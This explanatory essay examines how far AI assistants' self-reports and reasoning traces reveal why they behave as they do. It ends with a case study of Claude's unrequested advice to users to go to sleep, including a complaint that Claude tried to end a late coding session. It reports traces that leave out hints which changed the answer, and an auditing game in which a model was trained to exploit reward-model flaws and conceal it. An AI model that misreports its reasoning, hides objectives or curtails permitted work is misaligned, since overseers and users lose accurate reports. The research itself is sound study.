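When the relevant instruction is in the input, a model can copy it word for word, and a reader can check the copy. But the input doesn't show whether the instruction caused the previous reply, because that depends on the model's computation.

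### Explaining a particular reply

Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025) compares how Claude 3.5 Haiku added 36 and 59 with the model's own account of how it did so. Two processes ran in parallel, one estimating the rough size of the sum and the other working out its last digit. If the estimate is 88 to 97 and the last digit is 5, for example, the sum must be 95. When the researchers asked Claude how it had got the answer, it described the method taught in schools of adding the ones, carrying the 1 and adding the tens.

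Anthropic suggests that the model learned to explain arithmetic by imitating explanations people had written, but had to develop its own way of doing arithmetic. If so, the problem extends beyond arithmetic, because training data also contain many people's explanations of why they chose a word or made a joke, and a model can imitate those explanations regardless of how it produced its own words.

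The evidence comes from one small model doing a simple task, and Anthropic's method captures only a fraction of the computation, so the evidence can't rule out that the model did something like carrying. The method also requires access to the model's activations and a few hours of work even for a short prompt, so a user can't check a self-report this way.

An experiment Lindsey ran at Anthropic in 2025 comes closer to the question users ask. He gave Claude Opus 4.1 a sentence, asked what word came to mind, and filled in the reply himself with an unrelated word such as "bread". When he asked whether Claude had meant to say that, it normally answered, correctly, that the word was an accident. He then repeated the test while adding the internal pattern for "bread" to the model's activations as it processed the sentence. This made Claude more likely to accept the word as intended, and it made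 up a reason for having thought of bread.

Claude's answer about its intention depended on its earlier internal state, so it was not a pure guess. But the reason it gave was false, because Lindsey had inserted the word. A user who asks why ChatGPT mentioned a goblin is asking for the same kind of reason.

### Describing a trained habit

Models describe themselves more accurately when asked about a general tendency. Betley and colleagues (2025), whose work Lindsey summarises, fine-tuned models to make risky decisions and then asked them to describe their predisposition when choosing between two lotteries. The models answered that they were risk-seeking.

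That word could have been a lucky guess, so a related experiment by Plunkett and colleagues (2025) used habits that nobody could guess. They fine-tuned GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini to make choices using randomly generated weights for each attribute. A model might, for instance, have learned to count a flat's rent three times as heavily as its light. The models reported their weights accurately without seeing the choices they had made. These reports may come from stored knowledge about the habit rather than inspection of the model's current state. That distinction hardly matters for tracing a behaviour, since stored knowledge of a habit is still information about training.

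A model seems to need a good deal of training before it can accurately report a learned preference. Atkinson, Plunkett and Bau (2026) found in *Identifying Introspection From the Inside* that such reports could emerge after sustained fine-tuning, although no training example asked for one. During training, the preference moved to earlier layers of the model, which process the input sooner. The researchers think a model can describe a preference only if the preference is stored where the model's existing machinery for putting things into words can reach it. If so, a model could have a habit for some time before it can describe it, so a denial is weak evidence that the habit is absent.

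Researchers disagree about how much of a model's self-knowledge requires access that an outside observer would lack. In *Looking Inward* (2024), Binder and colleagues trained models to predict their own behaviour in hypothetical situations, and these models did better than other models trained on the same data. Song and colleagues later argued that models are better at predicting models similar to themselves, and that a model has no further advantage in predicting itself. *Me, Myself, and π* (2026) finds that leading models have some privileged access to how they would behave, but success on one task doesn't carry over easily to another.

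These experiments suggest that if a user had asked GPT-5.4 in March 2026 whether it mentioned goblins too often, a "yes" would have been some evidence that it did. It would have been weaker evidence than in the laboratory, where the researchers trained one strong habit on purpose. The model could hardly have explained that a reward for the Nerdy personality was responsible, because reward scores never appear in its input. Models trained later may have OpenAI's explanation in their training data, so one that gives the right cause may only be repeating it.

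### Noticing that something is unusual

Lindsey's main experiment tested whether models can detect a change to their own activations. He got a pattern for a word by recording the model's activations when it was asked to talk about that word, then subtracting the average for other words. He then told the model that researchers might inject "thoughts" into it, added the pattern to its activations in some trials, and asked whether it noticed an injected thought.

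With the best settings, Claude Opus 4.1 noticed and correctly named the injected word about 20% of the time. In 100 trials without an injection, none of Anthropic's released Claude models gave a false alarm. Only a "yes" was therefore informative. When Lindsey asked only whether Claude was experiencing anything unusual, without explaining the experiment, just 2 of 50 answers suggested that it was aware of the injected word. Users who ask an assistant what is going on usually have to ask a similarly open question, because they don't know what to tell it to look for.

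Several studies in 2026 narrowed what these results could show. *Can LLMs Introspect?* (Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel, 2026) added trials that left the model's activations alone and used a prompt telling the model that it was obsessed with some topic. Two open models, Llama 3.1 70B and Qwen3 32B, had roughly reproduced Lindsey's results, but they also labelled these new trials as injected thoughts. Even when the models could choose the prompt as the cause, they could not reliably distinguish the two cases.

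They seem to have detected that something was odd, but not where it came from. That is a serious limitation for tracing, where the user wants to know whether a behaviour comes from text or from inside the model. Singh and colleagues could not repeat the test on Claude, because outsiders have no access to its activations.

Lederman and Mahowald (2026), in *Emergent Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic*, tested whether two of the largest open models could detect injected concepts, using 821 concepts. At the best layer, Qwen reported an injection in 53.9% of trials that had one and in none of the 30 that didn't. But it often misidentified the concept, and 3,542 of its 4,733 wrong guesses were "apple". With one setting that worked well for detection, it also claimed 29% of the time to feel as though it had hands. They conclude that the models detected a disturbance and then confabulated its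 content.

Even correct answers may require little self-knowledge. In *A Closer Look at Language Model Introspection*, Rubin, Timmel and colleagues (2026) disturbed the activations for one of nine sentences in the open model OLMo 3 and asked it to identify the sentence. The released model was right 89.6% of the time. Early in training, its answers had been no better than chance, although a simple classifier reading its activations could already find the sentence 98.3% of the time. The classifier beat chance even on an untrained network. A disturbance evidently leaves a trace that is easy to read, so locating it is much easier than explaining why the model wrote a particular sentence. By contrast, *A mechanistic study of language model introspection* (2026) argues that the model processes information about its own state before it answers, and identifies internal components that influence whether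 it reports a disturbance and which location it gives.

An assistant's self-reports give some information about its training, but they are unreliable about the cause of a particular reply. ChatGPT's statement that it tends to be informal is modest evidence of a trained habit, but its explanation that it swore because Barlow had written "God damn" is only a hypothesis to test.

### Reasoning traces

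Many assistants write out their reasoning before they answer, and some apps show it. This text, called a reasoning trace, is better evidence than an explanation given afterwards because it can affect the answer. It also records tool use. Grok 4's visible searches for Musk's opinions were strong evidence because Grok had run them. A statement in the trace that xAI's views mattered would have been weaker evidence.

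Researchers measure how often traces omit a cause by adding a known cause to the prompt. Suppose a model answers B to a multiple-choice question, then switches to C when they ask again with an added line in which a professor favours C. The hint has changed the answer, so a faithful trace should include the hint.

Chen and colleagues (2025) ran such a test with six types of hint. *Lie to Me* (Young, 2026) reports that Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hints that had influenced it only 25% of the time, and DeepSeek-R1 39% of the time. The traces that left out the hint were longer than those that mentioned it, so a long, careful-looking trace is not necessarily complete. The hints were plain text in the models' input, so a trace can omit even the kind of cause that should be easiest for a model to report.

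*Are DeepSeek R1 And Other Reasoning Models More Faithful?* (Chua and Evans, 2025) reported an earlier test in which DeepSeek-R1 named the influence on its answer 59% of the time, compared with 7% for a DeepSeek model without reasoning training. The two figures for R1 show how much the rate depends on the test, but the gap between 59% and 7% is large enough to suggest that training a model to reason at length makes it name more of its influences.

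Young extended Chen's method to 12 open models and found rates from 39.7% to 89.9%. For hints that tested sycophancy, the overall rate was 53.9%. He also counted keywords and found acknowledgments of the hint in about 87.5% of the reasoning but only 28.6% of the final answers. Young thinks the models suppress the acknowledgment, but a keyword count can't show that. Final answers may leave out the hint just because they are short. Either way, a user who sees only the answer misses the information. Young also reports that three ways of scoring the same replies gave rates up to 12.9 percentage points apart, so small differences between models mean little.

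The less often real influences are mentioned in traces, the less a user can learn from a trace with no mention of a suspected cause. Suppose a user thinks there is a 50% chance that a reminder caused Claude's cooler tone, and the trace contains no mention of a reminder. If real influences are mentioned 25% of the time, and reminders that had no effect are never mentioned, the probability that a reminder was the cause falls only to about 43%. If real influences are instead mentioned 90% of the time, it falls to about 9%.

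Planted hints are artificial, but *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning In The Wild Is Not Always Faithful* (2025) found unfaithful reasoning without them. For example, a model asked whether river A is longer than river B, and then whether B is longer than A, may answer "yes" to both and give a different argument each time. Asking for an explanation doesn't necessarily help. *Training Large Language Models for Self-Explanation Faithfulness* (2026) reports that fine-tuned models had trouble stating the factors behind a decision even when they had correctly identified those factors.

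Users of current assistants can't easily look up how often a trace leaves out a cause. Anthropic and OpenAI publish some faithfulness tests, but their methods differ, and *Transparency Disclosures for Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (2026) finds that no leading developer reports a comprehensive set. A trace is therefore most useful when it names a cause, because that gives the user something specific to test.

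### Fable 5.1's account of its own rules

Fable 5.1 told Willison that its rules for ending conversations came from an unpublished block. This is a harder case, because he had no evidence beyond that statement. A year earlier he had called asking models about themselves "mostly a bad idea".

This statement is more credible than most self-reports because it concerns what text is in the input, not why Claude wrote something. It is also specific, and the other blocks Claude listed, for memory, past chats, web search, citations and file creation, correspond to real features of the app. The rules Claude gave differed from those in the published Fable 5 prompt, so it was not just repeating that page.

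There are other explanations, though. Claude apparently mentioned blocks only after Willison had pointed out that the rules were not on Anthropic's page, and a question like that encourages the model to come up with an explanation. Older prompts and leaked copies have been online for years, so Claude could have learned both the rules and the way Anthropic divides its prompts from its training data. In that case, Claude might have stated the rules accurately but been wrong about where they came from. Further evidence could help, but each type would leave some uncertainty.

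| Further evidence | What it would count against | What it would leave open |
|---|---|---|
| The same wording in separate sessions | A new guess each time | A stable guess, or text memorised in training |
| Accurate wording for passages that Anthropic has published | A general inability to report the input | Errors in the unpublished part |
| Claude asks for confirmation before it ends a chat on request | Rules that have no effect in the app | Whether the rules are in the prompt or the weights |
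| Anthropic confirms that the block exists | Invention of the block | Whether the block caused a particular chat to end |

Repetition is the easiest of these to get and to overrate, because the same model tends to make the same guess when given the same question. Two of Qwen's wrong guesses picked at random would both be "apple" about 56% of the time, although nobody had injected that concept. A long passage repeated word for word is better evidence than a repeated idea, but a model can also memorise long passages in training. In an app with memory, the second answer may come from a saved note about the first.

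A published passage makes a better test if it is newer than the model's training data. Fable 5.1's training data end in June 2026, and Anthropic published the rule on lyrics in September. If Claude can state that rule accurately with web search off, it is probably reading the rule in its input. That would make its report of the surrounding text more believable, but would not prove the report correct.

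A report is also more convincing if it changes when the facts change. Lindsey calls this grounding, and it is one of his criteria for introspection. Claude said the blocks depend on which features are enabled, so its description should change when a user turns memory off. If Claude still describes the same memory block, either the app leaves that block in place or Claude's description doesn't come from the input.

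A programmer can run a similar check on where the rules come from by asking Fable 5.1 through the API, without the app's prompt or its blocks, when it would end a conversation. If it gives the same detailed rules, the weights probably contain them, and little evidence remains for what Claude told Willison about their source. If it gives different rules, or says that it has no tool for ending conversations, the rules Willison got probably came from text in the app.

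## A procedure for tracing a behaviour, worked through on Claude's advice to sleep

Asking the same question with and without the app's prompt is one step in a longer procedure for tracing a behaviour. The order of the steps matters because someone who starts by asking the assistant for a reason, or by reading its prompt, often finds a plausible explanation early and then looks for evidence that fits it.

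1. Save the whole conversation and note the product, the model, the date and time, and the settings. Developers can change a prompt or a model without changing its name, so nobody can match an undated reply with the right documents later. The exact words matter because people may remember "it told me to go to bed" when the reply was "this is a good place to stop".
2. Send the same messages again in several new sessions. If the behaviour never comes back, it may have been a chance choice of words or a short-lived fault, and there is little left to test.
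3. Estimate how often it happens. Write down beforehand what counts as a case, collect a few hundred replies, and have them scored by someone who doesn't know which product each came from. A single reply from each product proves nothing.
4. Change one layer at a time. Turn off memory and custom instructions, then try another product with the same model, then the API with no system prompt of one's own, then an earlier model. If two things change together, either could explain a difference.
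5. Search the published prompts for the right model and date, then the versions just before and after. The experiments come first because they narrow down which prompts matter.
6. Search system cards, specifications and papers about training. These are the main public evidence about how the weights came to be as they are.
7. Look for a statement from the developer, which has data that outsiders lack. Note who made the statement and whether it comes with evidence.
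8. Grade the conclusion, so that a good guess doesn't turn into a fact when other people repeat it.

A behaviour that appears only after hours of conversation is harder to reproduce, because a new session starts empty. But a programmer can use the API to send a saved conversation as history and request the next reply repeatedly. In a post on users' wellbeing from the time of Claude Opus 4.5, Anthropic describes a similar technique called prefilling, and explains that the model reads the old replies as its own and tries to stay consistent with them. The saved conversation should therefore stop before the first advice to sleep, or the model may just continue the pattern.

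The same post shows how short tests can mislead. Claude Opus 4.1 responded appropriately to 97.2% of single messages that involved a clear risk of suicide or self-harm, but in only 56% of scenarios with several turns. The scenarios also differed from the single messages in other ways, so length may not explain the whole gap.

Going back to an earlier model is easiest through the API. A Japanese blog post, *Claude Opus 4.8がnerfされた可能性の検証v2*, quotes Anthropic's description of an API model name as a "single, fixed model snapshot". As long as Anthropic still offers Opus 4.6, its weights should be the same in December as in March. According to the post, the web app and Claude Code aren't as constant.

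Five grades are enough for the last step. An explanation is *established* if someone has removed the suspected cause, kept everything else the same and seen the behaviour stop, or if the developer has published evidence of similar strength. It is *likely* if it fits several observations better than other explanations do, *possible* if the evidence doesn't favour either side, and *unlikely* if the evidence favours another explanation. It is *excluded* only if it conflicts with a secure fact, such as a date. Each claim needs its own grade. For example, OpenAI's account of the goblins comes close to established for replies with the Nerdy personality, but is only likely for the spread to other replies.

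### The pattern to expect from each source

The table lists what a user should see if a behaviour comes mainly from one source.

| Source | When it starts | Where it appears | Role of conversation length | Effect of a contrary instruction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Line in the system prompt | On the date of a prompt edit, perhaps with no new model | In products that share the line | Little, it can affect the first reply | Uncertain, because two instructions conflict |
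| Reminder added during a chat | When the developer adds or rewrites the reminder | In products that use the reminder | Strong, with a sudden change partway through | May work until the reminder arrives |
| Training | With a new or updated model | In every product with that model, at different strengths | Varies, and may grow as cues build up | Often weakens the habit without ending it |
| Memory or personal settings | When the app saves a note or the user changes a setting | In one person's account | Little | May help, but deleting the note is a better test |
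| Software fault or changed setting | With a product update, and it ends with the fix | In the affected product or servers | Depends on the fault | Usually little |
| Switch to another model | When the developer changes the routing | Where the routing applies | May follow the topic more than the length | Depends on the other model |

The column on contrary instructions is the least informative. If a user writes "never mention sleep" and the advice stops, the instruction may have overridden either a trained habit or a line in a hidden prompt. Dates and products usually distinguish the sources better.

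Conversation length is also ambiguous, because the app may add a reminder at a certain length, but a trained habit may also depend on cues that build up, such as a user's third "one last question". Sending the saved conversation through the API, where the app's reminders should be absent, helps to distinguish the two.

### Counting replies

Suppose, with invented numbers, that a user collects 200 replies from each of two products. Claude advises sleep in 18 replies from the web app (9%) and 3 from the coding tool (1.5%). Fisher's exact test gives the probability of a split at least this uneven if the product made no difference. In that case, the 21 replies with the advice would be spread at random over all 400. The probability that at least 18 of them came from the web app would be

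P = [C(200,18) × C(200,3) + C(200,19) × C(200,2) + C(200,20) × C(200,1) + C(200,21)] / C(400,21) ≈ 0.00056,

where C(n,k) is the number of ways to choose k items from n. An equally uneven split in the other direction has the same probability, so the two-sided result is about 0.0011, or 1 in 900.

Chance is therefore a poor explanation, but the test can't show which difference between the products matters. It also requires independent replies. If all 200 continue the same saved conversation, they show how Claude behaves in that conversation and little about any other. It is better to take 10 replies from each of 20 conversations and compare the products within each conversation.

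Finding no cases also puts an upper bound on the true rate p. We can set this bound at the rate for which a sample of n replies would contain no cases only 5% of the time. Solving (1 − p)^n = 0.05 gives p ≈ 3/n, so if 200 replies contain no cases, the rate is probably below about 1.5%. If 20 replies contain none, the rate could still be as high as about 14%. Someone who tried the example's web app only 20 times would have a 15% chance of seeing no cases.

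A Bayesian update can combine different kinds of evidence. Suppose a user considers only two explanations, a line in the app's prompt and a habit from training, and gives them equal odds. She searches the published prompt and finds nothing. This result would be certain if training were the cause, but might have a 40% chance if a prompt line were the cause, because parts of the prompt are unpublished. The odds in favour of training become 1 ÷ 0.4 = 2.5 to 1, a probability of about 71%.

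She then sees the behaviour through the API with no system prompt. She considers this 80% likely if training is the cause and 10% likely if the app's prompt is, so the odds in favour of training grow eightfold, to 20 to 1, a probability of about 95%. These percentages are invented as well, and the result is only as reliable as they are. The calculation also leaves out other explanations, such as a reminder, which would each need a share of the initial probability.

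### What forum posts leave out

Many unexplained behaviours become known through forums, where people post what they find funny, annoying or strange. Suppose Claude advises sleep 1,000 times, 900 times at night and 100 times during the day. If users post about 1% of the night-time cases and 10% of the daytime ones, readers will see 9 posts about night-time advice and 10 about daytime advice. More than half of the posts then describe advice given at the wrong time, although 90% of the advice came at night.

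Posts can't show how often Claude suggests sleep either, because hardly anyone writes about an evening when it didn't. Press coverage also leads more people to notice and report a habit, so a rise in posts may not mean the habit has become more common.

Looking for many odd phrases at once also makes false findings more likely. Suppose someone compares two models on 40 phrases and treats any difference with a probability below 5% as a finding. Even if the models are identical, she has about an 87% chance of at least one false finding (1 − 0.95^40, if the phrases are independent). She can avoid this by choosing one phrase before she collects any replies, or by testing a suspicious phrase again on new replies. She can also divide the threshold by the number of phrases, which gives 0.00125 here, so the result of 0.0011 from the invented example would only just pass.

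Forum users run the same kind of search without keeping count. Thousands of people notice small coincidences in their chats, and the striking ones spread.

### What users reported about sleep

The reports of Claude's advice to sleep are a good test of the procedure because they are numerous and poorly documented. Quiroz-Gutierrez, writing in *Fortune* on 14 May 2026, found hundreds of people on Reddit who had received such advice, with reports dating from months earlier to the day before. Claude told some users simply to "get some rest" and told one, "Now go to sleep again. Again. For the THIRD time tonight…" Some found the advice thoughtful, and others were annoyed, partly because Claude often had the time wrong.

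IBM's *Why is Claude telling you to go to sleep?* (2026) adds the variants "call it a day" and "go garden". According to PCWorld's *Claude keeps nagging users to go to sleep* (2026), the habit had existed since at least March and affected models from Sonnet 4.6 to Opus 4.7. One user complained that Claude had tried to end a late coding session because "your work will be better after some sleep".

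These reports show that the behaviour exists, but they contain little of the information needed for the first steps. They quote replies without the rest of the conversation, the settings or the user's time zone, so nobody can repeat the exchanges exactly. None of the articles gives a rate. PCWorld's writer had never received the advice, which would be unsurprising if the behaviour were rare or if it were common only in long sessions.

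By 20 April, Anthropic had fixed the three faults behind that spring's complaints about Claude Code, so those faults cannot have caused the reports from mid-May.

### The rival explanations

Some users thought the advice was a deliberate feature to protect their wellbeing. Others suspected that Anthropic wanted to save computing power by getting people to log off. Exame's *O Claude manda você dormir* (2026) mentions that Claude had repeated outages as its popularity grew, which helps explain that suspicion.

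Quiroz-Gutierrez considers both theories unlikely because Claude receives no information about a person's usage, and because Anthropic had just made a deal for more computing capacity. But Claude doesn't need usage data to detect a long conversation, because the conversation is in its input. The second reason is also weaker than it looks, because the article's figure for the new capacity must be a mistake. It gives more than 300 gigawatts, which is over half the average electricity consumption of the United States. A better objection to the saving theory is that Anthropic already limits usage through allowances, which work at any hour and don't make its product look confused.

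Jan Liphardt, a Stanford bioengineering professor, told *Fortune* that Claude may be repeating a phrase that appears in similar situations in its training data. Those data include many books about people's need for sleep and the fact that they sleep at night. This would explain where the words come from, but every large model is trained on such books. If Claude advises sleep much more often than competing models do, as some users believe, something in its later training must have caused the difference.

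Claude's habit of advising sleep could come from training it to care about its users. Anthropic says in its post on wellbeing that it uses rewards to shape Claude's replies about suicide and self-harm, based on people's preferences and on data it generates from its own idea of Claude's character. If similar rewards favoured replies that showed concern when someone was struggling, Claude could have learned to show the same concern for programmers who are merely working late. The effects of the Nerdy reward spread in a comparable way. But the post doesn't mention advice about sleep, and no public data link such advice to a reward.

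The other popular explanation is the length of the conversation. Leo Derikiants, who runs a small AI research company, suggested to *Fortune* that a nearly full context window may lead the model to use closing phrases such as "good night". A Reddit user quoted in an IBM article argued that Claude realises it will soon make mistakes but is too polite to admit it. IBM finds this perhaps the most believable theory, but it requires Claude to predict its own errors and hide the prediction, and the article offers no evidence that Claude does either.

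A programmer could test the simpler version by filling most of the context window in two ways, once with a hundred short exchanges and once with a long technical manual and three questions. If a full window triggers the advice, it should appear in both cases. If Claude is responding to signs of a long evening with a person, the advice should appear mostly in the first. She could also delete remarks such as "I'm shattered" from the exchanges, because people who chat for five hours often say they are tired.

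### The prompts and the constitution

Derikiants also thought a hidden system prompt might be responsible. The *Fortune* article illustrates this with xAI's published prompts and doesn't mention that Anthropic publishes some too.

Most of these articles came out while the Opus 4.7 prompt dated 16 April was in use. The passage closest to an instruction about sleep is in a paragraph on mental health, where Anthropic asks Claude to show care for the person's "mental and physical wellbeing throughout the conversation". Anthropic also asks Claude to make sure, in ambiguous cases, that the person is approaching things in a healthy way. Either instruction could encourage a remark about rest, but neither requires it. The website Noqta lists a system prompt instruction among several overlapping causes of the sleep advice, a claim that goes further than the published text supports.

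The Opus 4.7 prompt also can't explain reports from March, because that model didn't exist yet. Opus users then had the Opus 4.6 prompt, which Willison dates to 5 February. A single line could still explain the whole episode if Anthropic had used it for both Opus models and for Sonnet 4.6. It could be in the long-conversation reminder or in an unpublished version of the core prompt, although Anthropic doesn't say when it began using unpublished versions.

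The wrong times are another clue. In a copy of the index page from October 2026, Anthropic gives the current date as an example of what the apps' prompt supplies, but doesn't mention the hour. If Claude gets only the date, it has to guess the time of day from the conversation, and some of its guesses will be wrong. If it gets the time in the wrong zone, the local hour of its mistakes should depend on where the user is. For example, 11:30 p.m. in Universal Time is 8:30 a.m. in Tokyo and 7:30 p.m. in New York in summer. Comparing complaints from different countries would show whether the hour of the advice varies this way.

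Anthropic's constitution gives some support to the theory that the advice to sleep comes from a trained concern for users' wellbeing, but it doesn't show that Anthropic wanted Claude to tell users to sleep. IBM quotes a passage that Claude "should pay attention to user wellbeing" and another against fostering excessive engagement or reliance that isn't in the person's interest. A model trained on these principles might well become less likely to prolong a chat. But neither passage includes an instruction to end one, and giving that advice at 8:30 in the morning serves neither principle.

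### Does it happen through the API?

The most useful comparison is with the API, but the published claims about it conflict. Owen, in *Claude's "Go to Sleep" Bug Explained*, treats the API as affected and recommends a system prompt line that forbids comments on the user's sleep, energy or wellbeing. He claims that this line reliably stops the advice and mentions about 200 long coding sessions with Opus 4.7. DevToolsPicks, in *Claude Keeps Telling You to Go to Sleep*, claims that the advice rarely appears when a program calls the API directly.

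Neither article gives counts, and DevToolsPicks doesn't describe any test. Owen doesn't report how often Claude gave the advice without his line, so readers can't tell how much the line helped. Even if all 200 sessions included the line and none contained the advice, that would only put the rate below about 1.5%, and the rate without the line might have been just as low. His sessions also went through ofox.ai, which sells access to many models and first published the article, so they didn't test Anthropic's API directly.

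Both claims could be true, since they concern different uses. DevToolsPicks describes programs that send structured requests with their own system prompt, while Owen describes long coding sessions. If the advice depends on a long, informal conversation, it will be rare in those programs and more common in the coding sessions. The length of the system prompt may also matter, as it did in the tests by Murray and colleagues.

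Some indirect evidence supports Owen. Both articles treat Claude Code as affected, and Claude Code reaches the model through the API with a different prompt from the web app's. If they are right, the habit can occur without the web app's prompt. The advice probably occurs through the API in long conversations, at an unknown rate.

A programmer could settle much of this with 20 saved conversations that led to the advice, each cut off just before Claude gave it. She would collect 10 replies to each from Opus 4.7 with no system prompt, then with the published prompt of 16 April, then with Owen's line. If the advice appeared without any prompt, the habit would almost certainly be in the weights, unless the API itself had added hidden text. If it appeared only with the published prompt, she could delete the wellbeing passages one at a time to see whether any of them caused it. Because all 20 conversations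 had already led to the advice, her results would overstate how often Claude gives it in ordinary use, but she could still compare the prompts fairly.

Users' attempts to stop the advice in the app are less informative. PCWorld reports that adding a custom instruction stopped the bedtime advice for some people but not for others. That would fit either a trained habit or a reminder that arrives after the user's instruction.

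### Anthropic's statement and the later models

Sam McAllister, who works at Anthropic, called the habit a "bit of a character tic" on X on 11 May, according to Exame. He said Anthropic was aware of it and hoped to fix it in future models. He also wrote that the time was often wrong, but that he found the advice very useful when it was right, if "too 'coddling' at times".

McAllister's remark suggests that the behaviour comes from the model's weights, because Anthropic uses the word "character" for traits that it trains into Claude, and it could have deleted a faulty prompt line within a day instead of waiting for a new model. The remark also suggests that the behaviour isn't a deliberate feature, since companies don't usually promise to fix something they meant to do. But it was a casual post, and McAllister gave no data and didn't name a cause. Two publications claim more than he wrote.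 DevToolsPicks says Anthropic sees the advice as a side effect of training on safety and wellbeing principles, and PCWorld says even Anthropic isn't sure of the reason.

Claude Opus 4.8 followed on 28 May. Its prompt appears in Anthropic's *Системные подсказки Claude Opus 4.8* (2026), the Russian edition of a page with English instructions. The prompt has new lines against several verbal habits, including pet names such as "sweetheart", but it has no line about sleep. A new instruction to avoid claims about the user's mental state might discourage "you sound exhausted", but it doesn't forbid advice to rest.

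The same prompt includes an instruction that Claude should never encourage people to keep talking to it. Claude was already giving the bedtime advice before that line was added, so the line can't be the cause. Asking Opus 4.8 about the cause would not help much, because its prompt also includes an instruction not to attribute its behaviour to a system prompt.

The list of reminders also changed, with the long-conversation reminder missing from the Opus 4.8 prompt but present again in the one for Opus 5. If that reminder triggered the advice and the lists are complete, the advice should have become rarer with Opus 4.8 and might have become more common again with Opus 5. The press reports from May all predate Opus 4.8, so they can't show whether this happened. The new weights could also cause a change in either direction.

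Anthropic's announcement of Opus 4.8 reports the company's best results so far on "supporting user autonomy and acting in the user's best interest". More respect for autonomy should mean less nagging, but a model could also treat sleep as in the user's best interest. A broad score can also rise while one narrow habit persists. The full assessment is in the system card, published the same day. Better evidence of a fix would come from counting how often Opus 4.7 and Opus 4.8 each give unrequested advice to rest in the same conversations.

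In July, Anthropic added an instruction to Opus 5's prompt that Claude should assume the person is "a capable adult" unless it suspects it is talking to a minor. This would be a sensible remedy for coddling in general, but the prompts of 30 October and 9 November still have no rule for or against advice about sleep. So if Anthropic has fixed the habit, it probably did so mainly through training.

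### The verdict

| Explanation | Grade | What would change the grade |
|---|---|---|
| The Claude Code faults of March and April caused the reports in May | Excluded | Evidence that the fixes had failed |
| The published Opus 4.7 prompt asks for the advice | Excluded | Nothing, the text is public |
| The tendency is in the weights | Likely | No advice in long API conversations without a prompt |
| Training Claude to care about wellbeing created the tendency | Possible | Anthropic's reward scores or training examples |
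| An unpublished prompt or reminder triggers it | Possible | The wording, or a sudden change at a fixed length |
| A nearly full context window triggers it | Possible | Tests with long inputs but few exchanges |
| Text about sleep in the pretraining data is enough to explain it | Unlikely | The same habit, equally often, in other companies' models |
| Anthropic wanted to save computing power | Unlikely | An internal document, or advice that follows demand |

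The evidence that the advice comes from the weights is its appearance in at least three models, reports of it in both chat and coding, and McAllister's remark. This evidence isn't conclusive, because nobody has published a controlled comparison and many of the articles repeat McAllister's remark and the same few Reddit posts, so they add less support than the same number of independent reports would.

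The prompts, press reports and announcements do not establish how often Claude gives the advice, which part of its training produced the habit, or whether a long conversation triggers it without any sign that the user is tired. They also do not show whether Opus 4.8 or a later model stopped giving it.

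## What cannot be established from outside

Several explanations of Claude's bedtime advice remain merely possible. A programmer could remove some of the uncertainty by comparing the app with the API, but some would remain however many replies she collected. The argument for this has three premises and a conclusion:

1. Several sources can produce the same behaviour.
2. Public documents cover only some of these sources.
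3. The tests that would separate the rest need training data, logs or internal versions of the model.
4. An outsider therefore often cannot identify the source.

Philosophers of science call it underdetermination when the available evidence fits more than one explanation. Extra data may not help, because in a Bayesian update evidence shifts the odds between two explanations only if it is more probable under one than under the other.

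Suppose a hidden line in the app's prompt and a trained habit would each make Claude mention sleep in 9% of long chats in the app. Any set of replies from the app is then equally probable under both explanations, so collecting more replies can't change the odds between them. Only an observation that is more probable under one explanation than the other can do that.

### Different sources with the same effect

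In *CertClaim*, Lu, Yang and colleagues (2026) measured how easily one source can be mistaken for another. They ran the open model Qwen3.5-27B as a coding agent in nine configurations that an honest provider might use. The configurations differed in system prompt, reasoning mode and number format, and one added notes from a project's memory. They also ran three altered versions of the model, including one that no longer refused requests.

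Three of the honest configurations differed from the default by 4.6 to 13.5, while the altered models differed by only 1.7 to 3.1 on the same scale. Changing a setting could affect behaviour more than changing the weights, so a user who takes a large change as proof of a new model may be seeing the effect of a setting instead.

Six published tests for swapped models all made this mistake in at least one configuration. Three of them, including the one by Gao and colleagues, wrongly rejected the honest provider every time it switched reasoning off. KBF, which had held up against software changes in its own trials, wrongly flagged the provider in 67.5% of audits of the model's thinking preset. When Lu and colleagues compared services only with the default configuration, the false-positive rate rose from 23.7% to 37.0% as the audit grew from one batch of tasks to four. The larger audits were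 better at detecting a real difference but attributed it to the wrong source.

One can object that two sources rarely match in every respect. A prompt edit takes effect on a particular date, a reminder arrives partway through a chat, and a server fault affects only some users. Lu and colleagues' method relies on such differences. It records how the genuine model behaves in each permitted configuration, combines several kinds of evidence, and accepts the provider's claim only if a single configuration fits all the evidence. In their trials, it kept false accusations within the set limit and separated genuine from substituted models almost perfectly.

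This objection weakens the premise considerably. An outsider can often tell whether a behaviour comes from the product or the model by comparing products, because sources that look the same in one may look different in another. But the method needs a list of permitted configurations and a trustworthy copy of the model. For closed models, Lu and colleagues used the developer's own API as the copy. That lets an outsider check a company that resells Claude, but it leaves nothing to compare Anthropic's own service with.

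The objection is much weaker when the possible causes all lie within training. If one model learned to write "goblin" from a reward and another from imitating old replies, both would use the word in every product from the day of release, so a user could hardly tell which cause was responsible.

### Sources that no public document covers

In November 2025, Future of Life Institute's *Indicator System Prompt Transparency* recorded no published system prompts for the frontier models of OpenAI, Google DeepMind or Meta. Anthropic publishes one version of its core prompt and withholds the others. Developers disclose even less about training. Xiao and Aranguri chose OLMo 2 for their experiments because they knew of no other recent, competitive family of open models whose developer releases the post-training data, the training software and the intermediate versions.

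The public record sometimes contains the source of a behaviour, because hidden text can leak and developers explain some faults themselves. Users found the Codex line about goblins before OpenAI explained it, and for a while the Claude app displayed the text of a reminder. But an outsider can't rely on such disclosures. When a search of leaks and announcements finds nothing, the relevant instruction may not exist, or it may not have been made public yet.

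### The auditing game

The claim that outsiders need internal access is harder to judge, because it depends a lot on what a patient tester can learn about a model by talking to it. Researchers have studied this with auditing games, in which one group hides something in a model and another tries to find it.

In the best-known auditing game, published in March 2025 as *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives*, Marks and colleagues at Anthropic trained a model to exploit flaws in the reward models that score AI replies, and to hide that it was doing so. One symptom was that it recommended bottled water too often, which a user would have seen as an odd habit. Four teams who didn't know the objective then investigated the model. The three teams with access to its weights and training data found the objective. The fourth team could only send the model messages through an API and did not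 find it.

The successful teams searched the training data, prompted the model in unusual ways, and used interpretability tools, which translate a model's activations into concepts that people can read. The result fits the premise well, but only one team lacked access, and it may have failed for other reasons. The same people also could not repeat the exercise once they knew the answer.

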